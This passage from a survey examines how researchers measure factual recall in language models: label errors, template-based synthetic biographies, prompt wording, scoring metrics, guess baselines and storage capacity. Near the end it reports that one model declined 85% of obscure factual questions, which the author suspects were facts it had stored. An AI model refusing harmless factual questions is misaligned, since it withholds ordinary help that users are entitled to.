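They then kept only subjects for which GPT-2 answered all three questions correctly. This left 94 countries and 243 of the original 4,000 people, or about 6%. The relations are also unusually easy to guess. Every person has a gender, a nationality and a continent, but these have relatively few values, and a name often suggests them. A person's employer or university would test memory more strictly, but many notable people had neither.

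The factual tables are a small part of ORION, which has 15 tasks, mostly about finding an answer in a text. Across 18 models, the transferred question preserved at least 70% of the correct answer's original probability in 98 of 106 model-task combinations. This comparison could include factual recall because the tables were complete.

### Wrong and debatable labels

Even a complete table can contain wrong or arguable answers. Ravfogel and colleagues describe T-REx as human-curated, and used it to check that their results did not depend on a list written by Claude. But Chang and colleagues point out that T-REx was built automatically and that its labels contain some noise. People edit Wikidata, but a program matched its facts to Wikipedia sentences.

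Occupations are a common problem because one person can have several. Tom Hanks is an actor, a producer and a director, so a table that lists one profession for him treats two true answers as errors. The dataset of Hernandez and colleagues has 821 rows for people's occupations, with only one answer each. It also lists one archenemy for each superhero, although Spider-Man arguably has several. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that it does not affect their results because they study the answer that the model gives. That is true of the rows they keep, but if a model calls Hanks a producer and the table lists "actor", their filter removes him before the experiment begins.

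In an editing experiment, the same fault can make a correct answer look like a failed edit. Suppose an edit is meant to change Hanks's profession from actor to producer. He is both, so the answer "actor" after the edit does not contradict the new one. But a test that requires "actor" to become less likely would count this against the editing method. Birthplaces avoid this problem because a person has only one, although sources may disagree about it or describe it more or less precisely.

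Simplifying answers can also make them debatable. ORION lists Muhammad Ali's continent as "America", probably because "North America" is more than one token. An example prompt gives Freddie Mercury's country as the UK, which matches his nationality but not his birthplace, Zanzibar. The examples placed before a question can also contain mistakes. One of the sample prompts for RAVEL gives the time zone of Los Angeles as "America/Santiago".

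### Removing facts from the training text

Filtering a table cannot show where a model learned the facts it gets right. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) changed the training text to find out whether a model that learns a fact in English can use it in Persian or has to learn it again from Persian text.

Their table has 500 facts, 25 for each of 20 relations, such as (Albert Einstein, place of death, Princeton). Claude Opus 4.6 generated candidates, and a native Persian speaker checked them against Wikidata and Wikipedia. The candidates from the Persian-speaking world kept repeating the same few subjects, so the reviewer replaced many of these candidates. The final table has 114 facts about subjects with ties to the Persian-speaking world and 386 about subjects known globally.

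Oji and colleagues could not reuse an older table as it was, because many of its facts would hardly appear in the Persian text, and removing them would change nothing. Other facts would be too easy, such as that the flag of Sweden belongs to Sweden. The researchers chose subjects that appeared often enough for removal to matter, but not so often that removing them would distort the rest of the text.

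They started with a model of 572 million parameters trained on English, and continued training copies of it on different versions of about 60 billion tokens of Persian text:

- In one version, they removed every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the attribute, such as Einstein and Princeton. They searched for alternative spellings and wordings too, which meant ten combinations for Einstein and physics.
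- In another, they removed every sentence that mentioned the subject at all.
- In a third, they replaced those sentences with neutral ones that kept the name. A model might otherwise fail only because it had never seen Einstein's name in Persian script.
- As a control, they removed a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence about the subjects and attributes in the table. This separates the effect of losing the facts from the effect of having less text.

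The models then had to choose the correct attribute from five candidates. Oji and colleagues selected one set of wrong candidates at random and made another set deliberately difficult. For an Iranian's birthplace, for example, the difficult candidates were other major Iranian cities, so a model could not answer correctly just by connecting a Persian name with Iran.

When every mention of the subjects was removed and the difficult candidates were used, the large majority of facts the model had learned in English did not carry over to Persian. Random candidates made the transfer look considerably better than it was. Removing only the sentences that contained both subject and attribute left some evidence for a fact. One likely reason is that a text can name Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that he died in Princeton.

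This weakens the assumption behind counts like the one in *From Data to Knowledge* that a sentence containing both names is a good proxy for an encounter with the fact. Oji and colleagues show that such counts can miss text that helps a model learn the fact.

Subjects with ties to the Persian-speaking world were far rarer in the English text, and facts about them hardly transferred. Facts about the most frequent of these subjects transferred at moderate rates. Frequent mention in English seems to help, but it did not guarantee that the model could use a fact in Persian. The experiment covers one small model and two languages with different scripts, so transfer could be higher between, say, English and Spanish.

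## Templates: how rows become training text and test prompts

Allen-Zhu and Li's program turns the rows of bioS into sentences using a pool of about 50 templates for each of the six attributes. For each biography, it picks one template at random from each pool and fills in the person's details. The table shows two biographies of Anya Briar Forger produced this way.

| Attribute | Templates in the pool | One biography | Another biography |
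|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 46 | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. | Anya Briar Forger came into this world on October 2, 1996. |
| Birth city | 49 | She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ. | She originated from Princeton, NJ. |
| University | 49 | She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. | She pursued advanced coursework at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. |
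| Major | 52 | She completed her education with a focus on Communications. | She dedicated her studies to Communications. |
| Employer | 47 | She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. | She developed her career at Meta Platforms. |
| Work city | 48 | She was employed in Menlo Park, CA. | She gained work experience in Menlo Park, CA. |

The pools allow about 13 billion different wordings of a biography, but each template appears in roughly 2,000 of the 100,000 biographies. Training therefore repeats every template many times, and the wording of a biography doesn't indicate whom it describes.

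In the simplest version of bioS, each person has one biography, about 73 tokens long. Its sentences always follow the order of the table, and only the first contains the full name. Allen-Zhu and Li varied this text in three ways, separately and in combination:

- They reworded it, by having the program draw new templates and write two or five biographies per person.
- They shuffled the sentences. Anya's biography might then open with "Anya Briar Forger originated from Princeton, NJ" and reach her birth date in the fifth sentence.
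- They replaced the pronouns with the full name, so that "She developed her career at Meta Platforms" became "Anya Briar Forger developed her career at Meta Platforms".

### Biographies written by a language model

Template sentences don't look much like the biographies people write. To make a more natural dataset, bioR, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the same rows to Llama, an open language model from Meta, and prompted it to write 50-word biographies. Llama sometimes left out an attribute, so they regenerated those biographies until all six were included. The order of the attributes varies from person to person.

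Llama also added details, describing Anya as a social media strategist who loves reading and travelling. Hunter Bennett Kenny works in Menomonee Falls, Wisconsin, according to his row, but Llama wrote that he lives in Brooklyn. It also shortened names, writing "MIT" for Anya's university, although the later test accepts only "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Allen-Zhu and Li used a larger model for bioR, with 302 million parameters instead of 124 million, because the text was more complex.

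### Testing on people the model has never been asked about

To get the scores of 9.7% and 96.6%, Allen-Zhu and Li first trained each model on everyone's biographies. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new kind of text) with six questions and answers about each person in half the population. Finally, they asked the same six questions about the other half and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the table exactly.

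This design rules out two explanations for a wrong answer. The model had stored the biographies, since it could recite them, and it had learned what the questions meant, since it could answer them almost perfectly for the people in the fine-tuning set. If it still failed on Anya, it could not retrieve the stored fact when given the question.

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers about the other half |
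|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

The models trained for the same number of steps, so the improvement did not come from more training. A model with one biography per person trained on each biography about 540 times, while a model with five per person trained on each about 108 times.

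Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a larger model, with 682 million parameters, for 1,350 passes through the biographies and tested many fine-tuning settings, but it still could not answer the questions. Natural prose was not enough either. A model trained on one bioR biography per person answered 10.0% of the questions correctly, about the same as a model trained on one template biography per person.

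### Why a model can recite a biography and fail the questions

In the simplest version of bioS, the model never has to connect Anya's name with her employer. Before "Meta Platforms" appears, the text has already given her birth date, birth city, university and major. Birth date and birth city alone have more than 13 million possible combinations, enough to identify nearly every one of the 100,000 people. So a model can learn that somebody born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, works for Meta, and recite the biography perfectly. That association doesn't help it answer "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", because the question contains neither the date nor the city.

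The scores for individual attributes fit this explanation. The model correctly answered 33% of the questions about the birth date, which comes straight after the name, but an average of only about 5% for the other five attributes. The results from linear probes, which read attributes from a model's hidden states, also fit. They could find nearly all of a person's attributes at the name only when the training text was varied.

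Shuffling removes the shortcut, because the name is then the only clue that always comes before the employer. But one shuffled biography per person is not enough, probably because its order is fixed and the model can memorise it. Zucchet and colleagues, who drew a new biography each time a person came up in training, also found that random order was crucial and that the model needed some variety of wording.

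Varied biographies of other people can also help a model answer questions about Anya. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. The original people still had one shuffled biography each, but the score on questions about them rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In the bioR version, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect, and the gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format. It seems that a model can learn to attach facts to names from some people's biographies, and then do so for everyone with a similar biography. Jang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals also suggests this.

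This makes the 9.7% less alarming for models trained on the web, where many people have varied biographies. The model that scored 9.7% was trained on only one wording of each fact.

### Mixing questions into the training text

Allen-Zhu and Li also put the questions into the first stage of training, along with the biographies. The model was again trained on everyone's biography but on questions about only half of the people. With one biography per person, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half on bioS and 77.7% on bioR.

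The model first learned the answers for people whose questions were in the training text, and then became better at predicting those people's biographies. Later, it caught up on everyone else's biographies and started to answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from old exam papers. Questions and answers made up 80% of the training text, and a higher share gave better results. By comparison, only 2% of Llama's training text came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

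Zhang and colleagues tested whether the order of training still matters for models that have already learned from ordinary text. They trained three such models, with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, on biographies of their invented people and questions about them, either in two stages or mixed together. The models given mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher on questions about people who had appeared only in biographies, although models trained either way had stored the biographies.

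Their explanation is that mixed training uses the same weights to produce an attribute in a biography and in an answer, so it favours changes that help with both. In two-stage training, nothing in the first stage pushes the model to store facts in a form it can use to answer questions. Zhang and colleagues compared the hidden states that a Llama model produced for a biography and for a question about the same person. For one of the six attributes, the two states were similar enough to make a correct answer likely for 76% of people after mixed training and for 20% after two-stage training. They note that their biographies were clean and never contradicted facts the models had already learned, so the result may not carry over to messier text.

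Learning by rote first can sometimes work. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had eight language models memorise pairs of subjects and attributes joined by a meaningless made-up token. After fine-tuning on a small set of prompts that put the relation into words, the models could use these prompts to recall the memorised facts. This may have worked where training on a fixed-order biography did not because there were no earlier sentences about the subject for the model to rely on. A model that has already learned from ordinary text also knows what "was born in" means, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to learn this from the biographies.

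Researchers who add invented facts to training text now tend to vary the wording much more than Allen-Zhu and Li did. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used a language model to write 200 to 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. Five versions had been enough for bioS, but the researchers wanted to match more closely how facts are scattered across real text. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) also uses generated questions and answers, and suggests that they may help by teaching a model to use what it has stored.

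### Keeping test wordings out of the training text

To tell recall from recitation, researchers need a wording that the model has not seen for the fact in question.

Zucchet and colleagues used a language model to help write 25 templates per attribute. For each person, the program picks 20 for training and keeps five for testing. The choice differs from person to person, so "is a native of" may be a test template for Anya and a training template for most other people. The model being tested has therefore been trained on the wording, but never on a sentence that uses it for Anya's birth city.

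They also checked by hand that every template names the person and makes the relation clear before giving the attribute. "Princeton, NJ, is where Anya Briar Forger was born" would be useless as a test because the city comes before the name. With the right order, every biography can also serve as a set of recall prompts, so the researchers can track what a model knows during training without fine-tuning it on questions each time. They inserted the names and attributes after splitting the templates into tokens, because otherwise the year at the end of a sentence could merge with the full stop into a single token.

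Splitting the templates by person can show that a fact is not tied to one sentence, but it doesn't test unfamiliar wordings, because the model has been trained on every test wording with other people's facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's questions have the same limit, because the fine-tuning set contains the same six questions about half of the population. A model could pass either test and still fail when a request takes a form it has not been trained on, as one of Jang and colleagues' models did when they asked for capitals in the form of a list item.

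In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, the researchers wrote the test questions separately from the documents and kept them out of the training text. Researchers cannot do this for facts that a model learned from the web.

### How far the wording moves a score

A model trained on web text can fail a test that uses only one template, even if it has learned the fact. "Dante was born in" can be followed by "Florence" or "1265", and both are true, but only "Florence" counts as correct in a table of birthplaces. Other templates may be awkward or unlike anything in the training text.

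Zhao and colleagues designed the MyriadLAMA dataset to measure this. They wrote five templates by hand for each of 41 relations, had GPT-4 rephrase each template 19 times, and had people check the results. They also used alternative names for the subjects, which brought the total to about 6.5 million prompts, or 263 for each pair of subject and relation. Then they drew random sets of prompts 50,000 times and compared the scores.

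With Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, the best and worst sets were 26 percentage points apart on the same facts. Two prompts about the same fact produced matching answers in only 13% of cases.

Other studies give very different figures, partly because they measure different things. The 95-point change that Fouilhé and colleagues produced by rewording a question came from prompts that contained a false statement, so it measures whether a model follows its memory or the prompt. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) rephrased several standard tests, some of which require reasoning as well as recall, and found that models gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions. The most consistent models were often not very accurate, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

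Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that wording matters less than it used to. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, they wrote questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each in two versions, one close to the article's wording and one in more natural language. They put both versions to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and found no significant difference between the versions in any of 104 statistical tests.

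This doesn't necessarily contradict MyriadLAMA. Calderon and colleagues used complete questions and discarded any that were ambiguous, while Zhao and colleagues had models fill blanks in sentences, some of them stilted. Calderon and colleagues also tested mostly newer and stronger models. And their tests compared overall scores, which would be the same if a model could answer some questions correctly only in the first wording and as many others only in the second.

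How well known the subject was did make a difference, and so did the direction of the question. Calderon and colleagues asked where the band Oasis played their first gig, and also which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts they counted as stored when the question followed the direction of the Wikipedia text, and 74% when it was reversed. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder. Swapping the blanks in a template therefore creates a different test of the same fact.

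Calderon and colleagues also found that the strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. They counted a fact as stored if a model supplied it more often than not in at least one of two tasks that began with the preceding text of the article. They counted it as recalled only if the model answered each of the four questions about it correctly more often than not, including both reverse ones. Some of the gap comes from this stricter standard for recall.

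### Worked examples, averages and the best template

One remedy is to put worked examples in the prompt. Before asking for Dante's birthplace, a researcher can list four other people with theirs. Zhao and colleagues tried this with examples that resembled the test prompt to different degrees, always leaving out the fact in question. These are the results for Llama2-7B:

| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst wordings | Answers of one word, as requested |
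|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 26.0 points | 48% |
| Four, from any relation | 48.2% | 22.5 points | 82% |
| Four, from the same relation | 62.9% | 12.2 points | 91% |
| Four, from the same relation and template | 66.2% | 2.9 points | 93% |

Even examples from unrelated relations raised the score by 14 points. They contain nothing about birthplaces, so they must have helped mainly by showing the model what sort of reply to give. The low score without examples was therefore due in large part to the model's failure to identify the task.

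Examples from the same relation are harder to judge. They make clear that the answer should be a city and not a year, as a researcher wants, but they also show the model typical answers, which may improve its guesses. Zhao and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that models have memorised more than they can recall from a bare prompt. That is probably right for many of the facts, but the scores alone don't show whether the examples helped the model recall a particular fact or only improved its guess.

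Averaging over 100 templates limits the effect of a single bad one. Some templates favour a particular answer regardless of the subject. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text, the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements" led a model to give "science" a probability of 53%, against an average of 8% for all templates of that relation. But the average also includes every clumsy paraphrase, so a score of 33.9% doesn't separate facts that the model has not stored from wordings that it cannot handle. The 100 templates are also not independent, because they consist of five sentences and 19 rephrasings of each.

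Researchers can instead use the best template for each relation, which raised Llama2-7B's score from 33.9% to 65.8% without any examples. They should choose the template on one set of facts and test it on another, because templates that happen to suit the test facts would inflate the score. When the prompt included four examples in the same template, choosing the best template added only about six points, so researchers who use examples gain much less from searching for it.

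Even the best template misses some facts that other templates retrieve. Zhao and colleagues also counted a fact as known if any of its prompts produced the right answer. By this measure, Llama2-7B scored 81.5% without examples and 81.3% with them, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on what the model has stored. But with an average of 263 prompts per fact, a model is more likely to be right by chance than in Petroni and colleagues' test with one template. If a relation has only six possible answers, such as the continents, a model that has stored nothing about the subject and changes its answer with the wording will almost certainly give the right one at least once.

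## Scoring recall and allowing for guesses

Suppose a model completes "Anya Briar Forger was born in" with "Princeton, New Jersey". Allen-Zhu and Li would mark this wrong, because their table has "Princeton, NJ" and they accept no synonyms or partial matches. A grader who checked only the first token would mark it right, but would also accept "Princeton, Texas". A grader who looked at the model's probabilities might find that "Princeton" had 99%, or that it narrowly came first with 3%. The scoring method therefore determines whether the model counts as having recalled the fact, and how much credit it can get by guessing.

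### From exact match to attribute loss

Exact match is the share of questions for which the model's answer $\hat a_i$ is identical to the attribute $a_i$ in the table:

$$\text{exact match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues have the model write as many tokens as the correct answer contains, picking the most likely token each time, so anything it would have added afterwards doesn't count. A model is unlikely to pass exact match by luck when there are many possible answers. But exact match can miss progress during training, because a model that has Princeton as a close second choice scores zero, the same as one that has learned nothing about Anya.

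First-token accuracy compares the model's most likely next token with the first token of the attribute, $a_{i,1}$, where $q_i$ is the recall prompt:

$$\text{first-token accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_w\, p(w \mid q_i) = a_{i,1}\Big]$$

Scoring only the first token of an answer takes one prediction per question. Allen-Zhu and Li used this measure to track their models during training and found that accuracy on whole attributes behaved similarly. That may not hold elsewhere, since many universities' names start with "University", and a model can predict that word without recalling where somebody studied.

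Hit@10, the measure that Ou and colleagues used, is more lenient, because the first token only has to be among the model's ten most likely:

$$\text{Hit@10} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{rank}(a_{i,1}) \le 10]$$

Hit@10 can detect a fact before the model is able to state it, so a high score doesn't mean that the model would answer correctly.

Attribute loss uses the probabilities themselves. For an attribute of $T$ tokens, it is

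$$\ell(a) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) = -\ln p(a \mid q)$$

The loss is zero if the model is certain of the right answer and grows as the model gives that answer less probability. It is measured in nats, the equivalent of bits for natural logarithms. Zucchet and colleagues sum the loss over the tokens of each attribute, then average over attributes. They preferred this measure for most of their analysis because it changes more steadily than accuracy.

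A few confident mistakes can dominate an average loss. If a model gives the right city for a person a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8 nats, compared with 5.3 nats if it treats 200 cities as equally likely. The measure also depends on exact wording. If the listed answer is "NJ", any probability the model gives to "New Jersey" doesn't count.

Researchers can also require the right answer on several templates. Piterbarg and colleagues count a fact as recalled only if the model gives it exactly on at least four of five:

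$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_{ij} = a_i] \ge 4\Big]$$

Here $\hat a_{ij}$ is the answer to template $j$. A model that was right half the time on each template, independently, would pass for only 19% of the facts. The rule removes answers that depend on wording, but a model that names the same city for everybody will still pass for the people born there. Piterbarg and colleagues also tested formats that the model had trained on, so their rule measures consistency, not whether the model can handle a new wording.

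### What a model scores without knowing anyone

Imagine a model that has learned how common each birth city is and nothing about individuals. It must give everybody the same probabilities, $q(a)$. If $p(a)$ is the actual share of people born in city $a$, its average loss is

$$-\sum_a p(a)\ln q(a) = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a) + \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The last sum is never negative and is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. So the lowest loss this model can reach is the remaining term, the entropy of the attribute distribution. Zucchet and colleagues call this loss the no-knowledge baseline. If people's names are unrelated to their attributes, a model with a lower average loss must have learned something about particular people.

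When $n$ values are equally likely, the entropy is $\ln n$. For the 200 cities in bioS, it is $\ln 200 \approx 5.30$ nats, or 7.64 bits. A model that guesses one complete city name is right 0.5% of the time.

The number of tokens in a name doesn't affect the 5.30 nats. Suppose five of the 200 cities begin with "San". A model that has learned only the list gives "San" a probability of 5 in 200, a loss of 3.69 nats, and then "Antonio" a probability of 1 in 5, a loss of 1.61 nats, for the same total of 5.30. This is why Zucchet and colleagues don't divide the loss by the number of tokens. An average over tokens would make recall look better for cities with long names.

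On Hit@10, the model that has learned only the list scores at least 5%, because its top ten tokens can be the first tokens of ten cities. It scores higher when cities share a first token. In Ou and colleagues' list of 221 cities, 13 names begin with "San", "Santa" or "Fort". If each of these words is a single token, the model can cover at least 20 cities with ten tokens and score 9%. On birth dates that begin with the month, it would score 83%, because its top ten can include ten of the twelve months.

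The table gives the baselines for all six attributes in bioS. Allen-Zhu and Li report the first-token figures, and the others follow from the lists.

| Attribute | Possible values | Best guess, whole value | Best guess, first token | No-knowledge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 0.0015% | 8.3% | 11.12 nats |
| Birth city | 200 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.30 nats |
| University | 300 | 0.33% | 37.0% | 5.70 nats |
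| Major | 100 | 1% | 4.0% | 4.61 nats |
| Employer | 263 | 0.38% | 1.5% | 5.57 nats |
| Work city | set by employer | about 14% | 14.8% | below 5.57 nats |

Universities are slightly harder to guess than cities when the whole name must match, but about fifteen times easier when only the first token must match. A model can average 11% first-token accuracy across the six attributes without having learned anything about the people.

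There is a simple way to correct for this. If a model knows a share $k$ of the facts and makes the best available guess on the rest, with a success rate of $g$, its score is $s = k + (1-k)g$, so

$$k = \frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

A first-token accuracy of 60% then corresponds to knowing 59% of the birth cities but only 37% of the universities. The formula treats every fact as either known or unknown, so attribute loss works better for a model that has narrowed the choice to a few cities.

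For real people, even the entropy baseline can count guesses as recall, because a name may hint at the answer. The name of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti suggests Italy. If that hint narrows the choice to 20 equally likely cities, the expected loss falls from 5.30 to 3.00 nats and the guess rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, even if the model has stored nothing about Conti. A fairer baseline would use both the name and the frequencies, but nobody can list every hint in a real name.

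### Three phases of learning

Zucchet and colleagues used the baseline to work out what a model learns at each stage of training. Most of their models had 44 million parameters and trained on biographies that drew on different lists from those in bioS, including one of 800 cities from around the world. With lists of those sizes, the baseline is about 6.8 nats per attribute.

In the short first phase, the model learns how common each value is, and the loss falls to the baseline. Without the baseline, this would look like progress in learning about people. During the plateau, the loss stays at the baseline and accuracy near zero. The loss drops below the baseline only in the third phase. The same pattern appeared with other learning rates and model sizes, and with a different architecture that doesn't use attention.

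Zucchet and colleagues take the longer plateau in larger populations as support for a statistical explanation. In their account, a model has to train on several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to her, and each person appears less often in a larger population.

But the model does change during the plateau. To find out how, the researchers saved copies of a model at different points in its training. They then trained a new model from scratch using a saved copy's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier token. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With patterns from very early in training, it learned more slowly than with those of an untrained model. The early copy attended mostly to words such as "born in", which indicate the kind of attribute, and too little to the person's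 name.

Their explanation is that training can't efficiently link an attribute to a name until attention connects the two. Before that, the corrections from a wrong answer spread over irrelevant words. The patching experiment shows that attention is a bottleneck, at least in models of this size.

Uneven data shortens the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues made the $i$-th person appear with a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so everyone is equally likely to appear when $\alpha = 0$, and higher values favour a few people. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, but the model then learns slowly about the people who rarely appear. The model did better when training began with a small group and later switched to the whole population, with everyone equally likely to appear.

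A score of zero on a large table can therefore mean that training stopped too early, while a model with enough capacity for the facts was still on the plateau.

The baseline is also useful for testing how a model handles people it has never encountered. Ideally, the model would fall back on the frequencies, and its loss would stay at the baseline. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models became overconfident about unfamiliar people as they began to learn about the people in the table.

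### When other text competes for capacity

Storing Anya's birth city reduces the loss by 5.30 nats each time a text gives the city, so the total reduction depends on how often texts give it. Gu and colleagues' explanation, that biographies and web pages compete for limited capacity, is based on this trade-off.

This predicts a jump instead of gradual improvement, because the biographies of people who appear equally often all become worth storing at about the same point. With 1.28 million people, a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less of the training text. At 40%, it recalled about 80% of the facts. Gu and colleagues scored by exact match, which could create a false jump by hiding partial progress, but they found the same abrupt change in the loss.

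They also derived how often a fact must appear before a model of size $M$ learns it:

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow, and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ of Zucchet and colleagues. From that loss, Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28, and their experiment with biographies gave 1.15. With the measured exponent, doubling a model's size lets it learn facts about 2.2 times rarer.

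The theory also suggests an odd remedy, removing people from the table so that those who remain appear more often. In the experiment with 1.28 million people, keeping a random 25% raised accuracy from near zero to 23.5%, and keeping 56% raised it to 39.8%, but at 62.5% accuracy was near zero again. A recall score from such a mixture depends as much on the competing text as on the table.

### Counting knowledge in bits

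Accuracy on cities and accuracy on birth dates aren't directly comparable, because a birth date carries about twice as much information. Counting in bits solves this. The information that a model has stored about a column is the no-knowledge baseline minus its loss:

$$\text{stored bits per person} = \log_2 n - \frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

For the city column, a loss of 5.30 nats means the model has stored zero bits per person, and a loss of zero means it has stored 7.64. A model that has narrowed each person's birthplace to 20 equally likely cities has a loss of 3.00 nats and has stored 3.3 bits per person, although its exact-match accuracy would be only 5%.

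Allen-Zhu and Li apply this to a whole table. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, they define the capacity ratio as

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

$N_0$ is the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The model's average loss is $p_1$ on a name and $p_2$ on all the attributes of one person. Both losses exclude the rest of the text, because predicting a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance" does not depend on any fact about Anya.

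Without the bit for the pronoun, the five independent columns of bioS hold about 46.6 bits per person. At 2 bits per parameter, one person's attributes take up about 23 parameters. A model with 124 million parameters could store a table of nearly 5 million people, including their names, if each fact appeared 1,000 times in its training data.

The estimate of 2 bits per parameter held up well in these experiments, which covered tables of 10,000 to 10 million people and models of 1 million to 500 million parameters. No model exceeded 2.3 bits per parameter, and models learned almost perfectly any table that required no more than 1.8. Rounding each trained weight to 8 bits made almost no difference to capacity, so facts can take up a quarter of the space in such a model. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

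Extra computation doesn't seem to increase capacity. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies the same measure to models that run their layers several times with the same weights. According to Piterbarg and colleagues, it found essentially the same capacity however many times the layers ran. Piterbarg and colleagues use a cruder score themselves, in which each recalled attribute counts for its full number of bits and every other attribute for none, up to 33.39 bits per person.

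Training one model on one table isn't enough to measure the model's capacity. If the table is small, the model can recall it perfectly and still store little information per parameter. In later work comparing architectures, Allen-Zhu therefore varied both the number of people in the table and the size of the model to find the limit.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter also comes from training on biographies alone. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures per fact, but only by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000. Putting a special token at the start of every useful text, much as a web address might identify Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. These results, like those of Gu and colleagues, suggest that a model trained on the web stores far less than 2 bits per parameter about rarely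 mentioned people.

Even two versions of the same facts can interfere with each other. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports on models with 35 million parameters, trained on biographies of 15,000 invented people and on questions and answers about them. The models answered nearly all the questions correctly but were less accurate on the biographies than when each format had its own tokens. The researchers conclude that the formats compete for capacity. Yet if these profiles contain about as much information as those in bioS, the table holds less than a million bits, while 35 million parameters could store about 70 million bits, so the competition may have had another cause, such as too little training.

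### Estimating a model's size from what it recalls

If larger models store more facts, a recall score should help estimate a model's size when its developer keeps that secret. Bojie Li (2026), who is not the Li who co-authored bioS, tried to make such estimates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. The test originally had 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from widely known facts to very obscure ones. Many ask when an institution was founded, which a model can't work out by reasoning. Li kept 1,311 questions after removing those with ambiguous names.

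Li sorted the questions with six models of increasing strength. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model can answer it and the third can't. Li dropped any question that a weaker model answered and a stronger one missed. This method builds some of the expected relation between size and recall into the test, but the relation also holds for models that weren't used in the sorting.

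Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.910$). Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Later models did not recall measurably more than earlier ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, total parameter count predicted recall better than the number used per token.

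The 90% prediction interval for an individual model's size extends about threefold in either direction, since an error of 8 points in the score changes the estimated size by a factor of about 3.2. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The true uncertainty is greater for models this large, since few open models are available for comparison.

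This calculation does not directly use the figure of 2 bits per parameter. A founding year carries perhaps 9 bits of information, so the answers to all 1,400 questions would fit into a tiny model. Li treats the questions as a sample of everything a model might have stored, and the sample would become useless if developers trained on it.

A more immediate problem is that refusals can make a model seem smaller than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Taken at face value, the 21.5-point drop would mean the newer model is about 22 times smaller. Li thinks it more likely that the newer model stored many of these facts but declined to give them, though the older model's answers can't prove this. Size estimates for models that often decline to answer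 are therefore best read as lower bounds.

An earlier version of the test addressed this by deducting points for wrong answers, so that a refusal scored better than a wrong guess. Li removed the deduction after two outside readers, who write as Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the scoring differed from its description and that the estimates for the strongest models depended heavily on the size of the deduction. Wrong answers and refusals now both score zero, which is simpler but rewards models that always guess.

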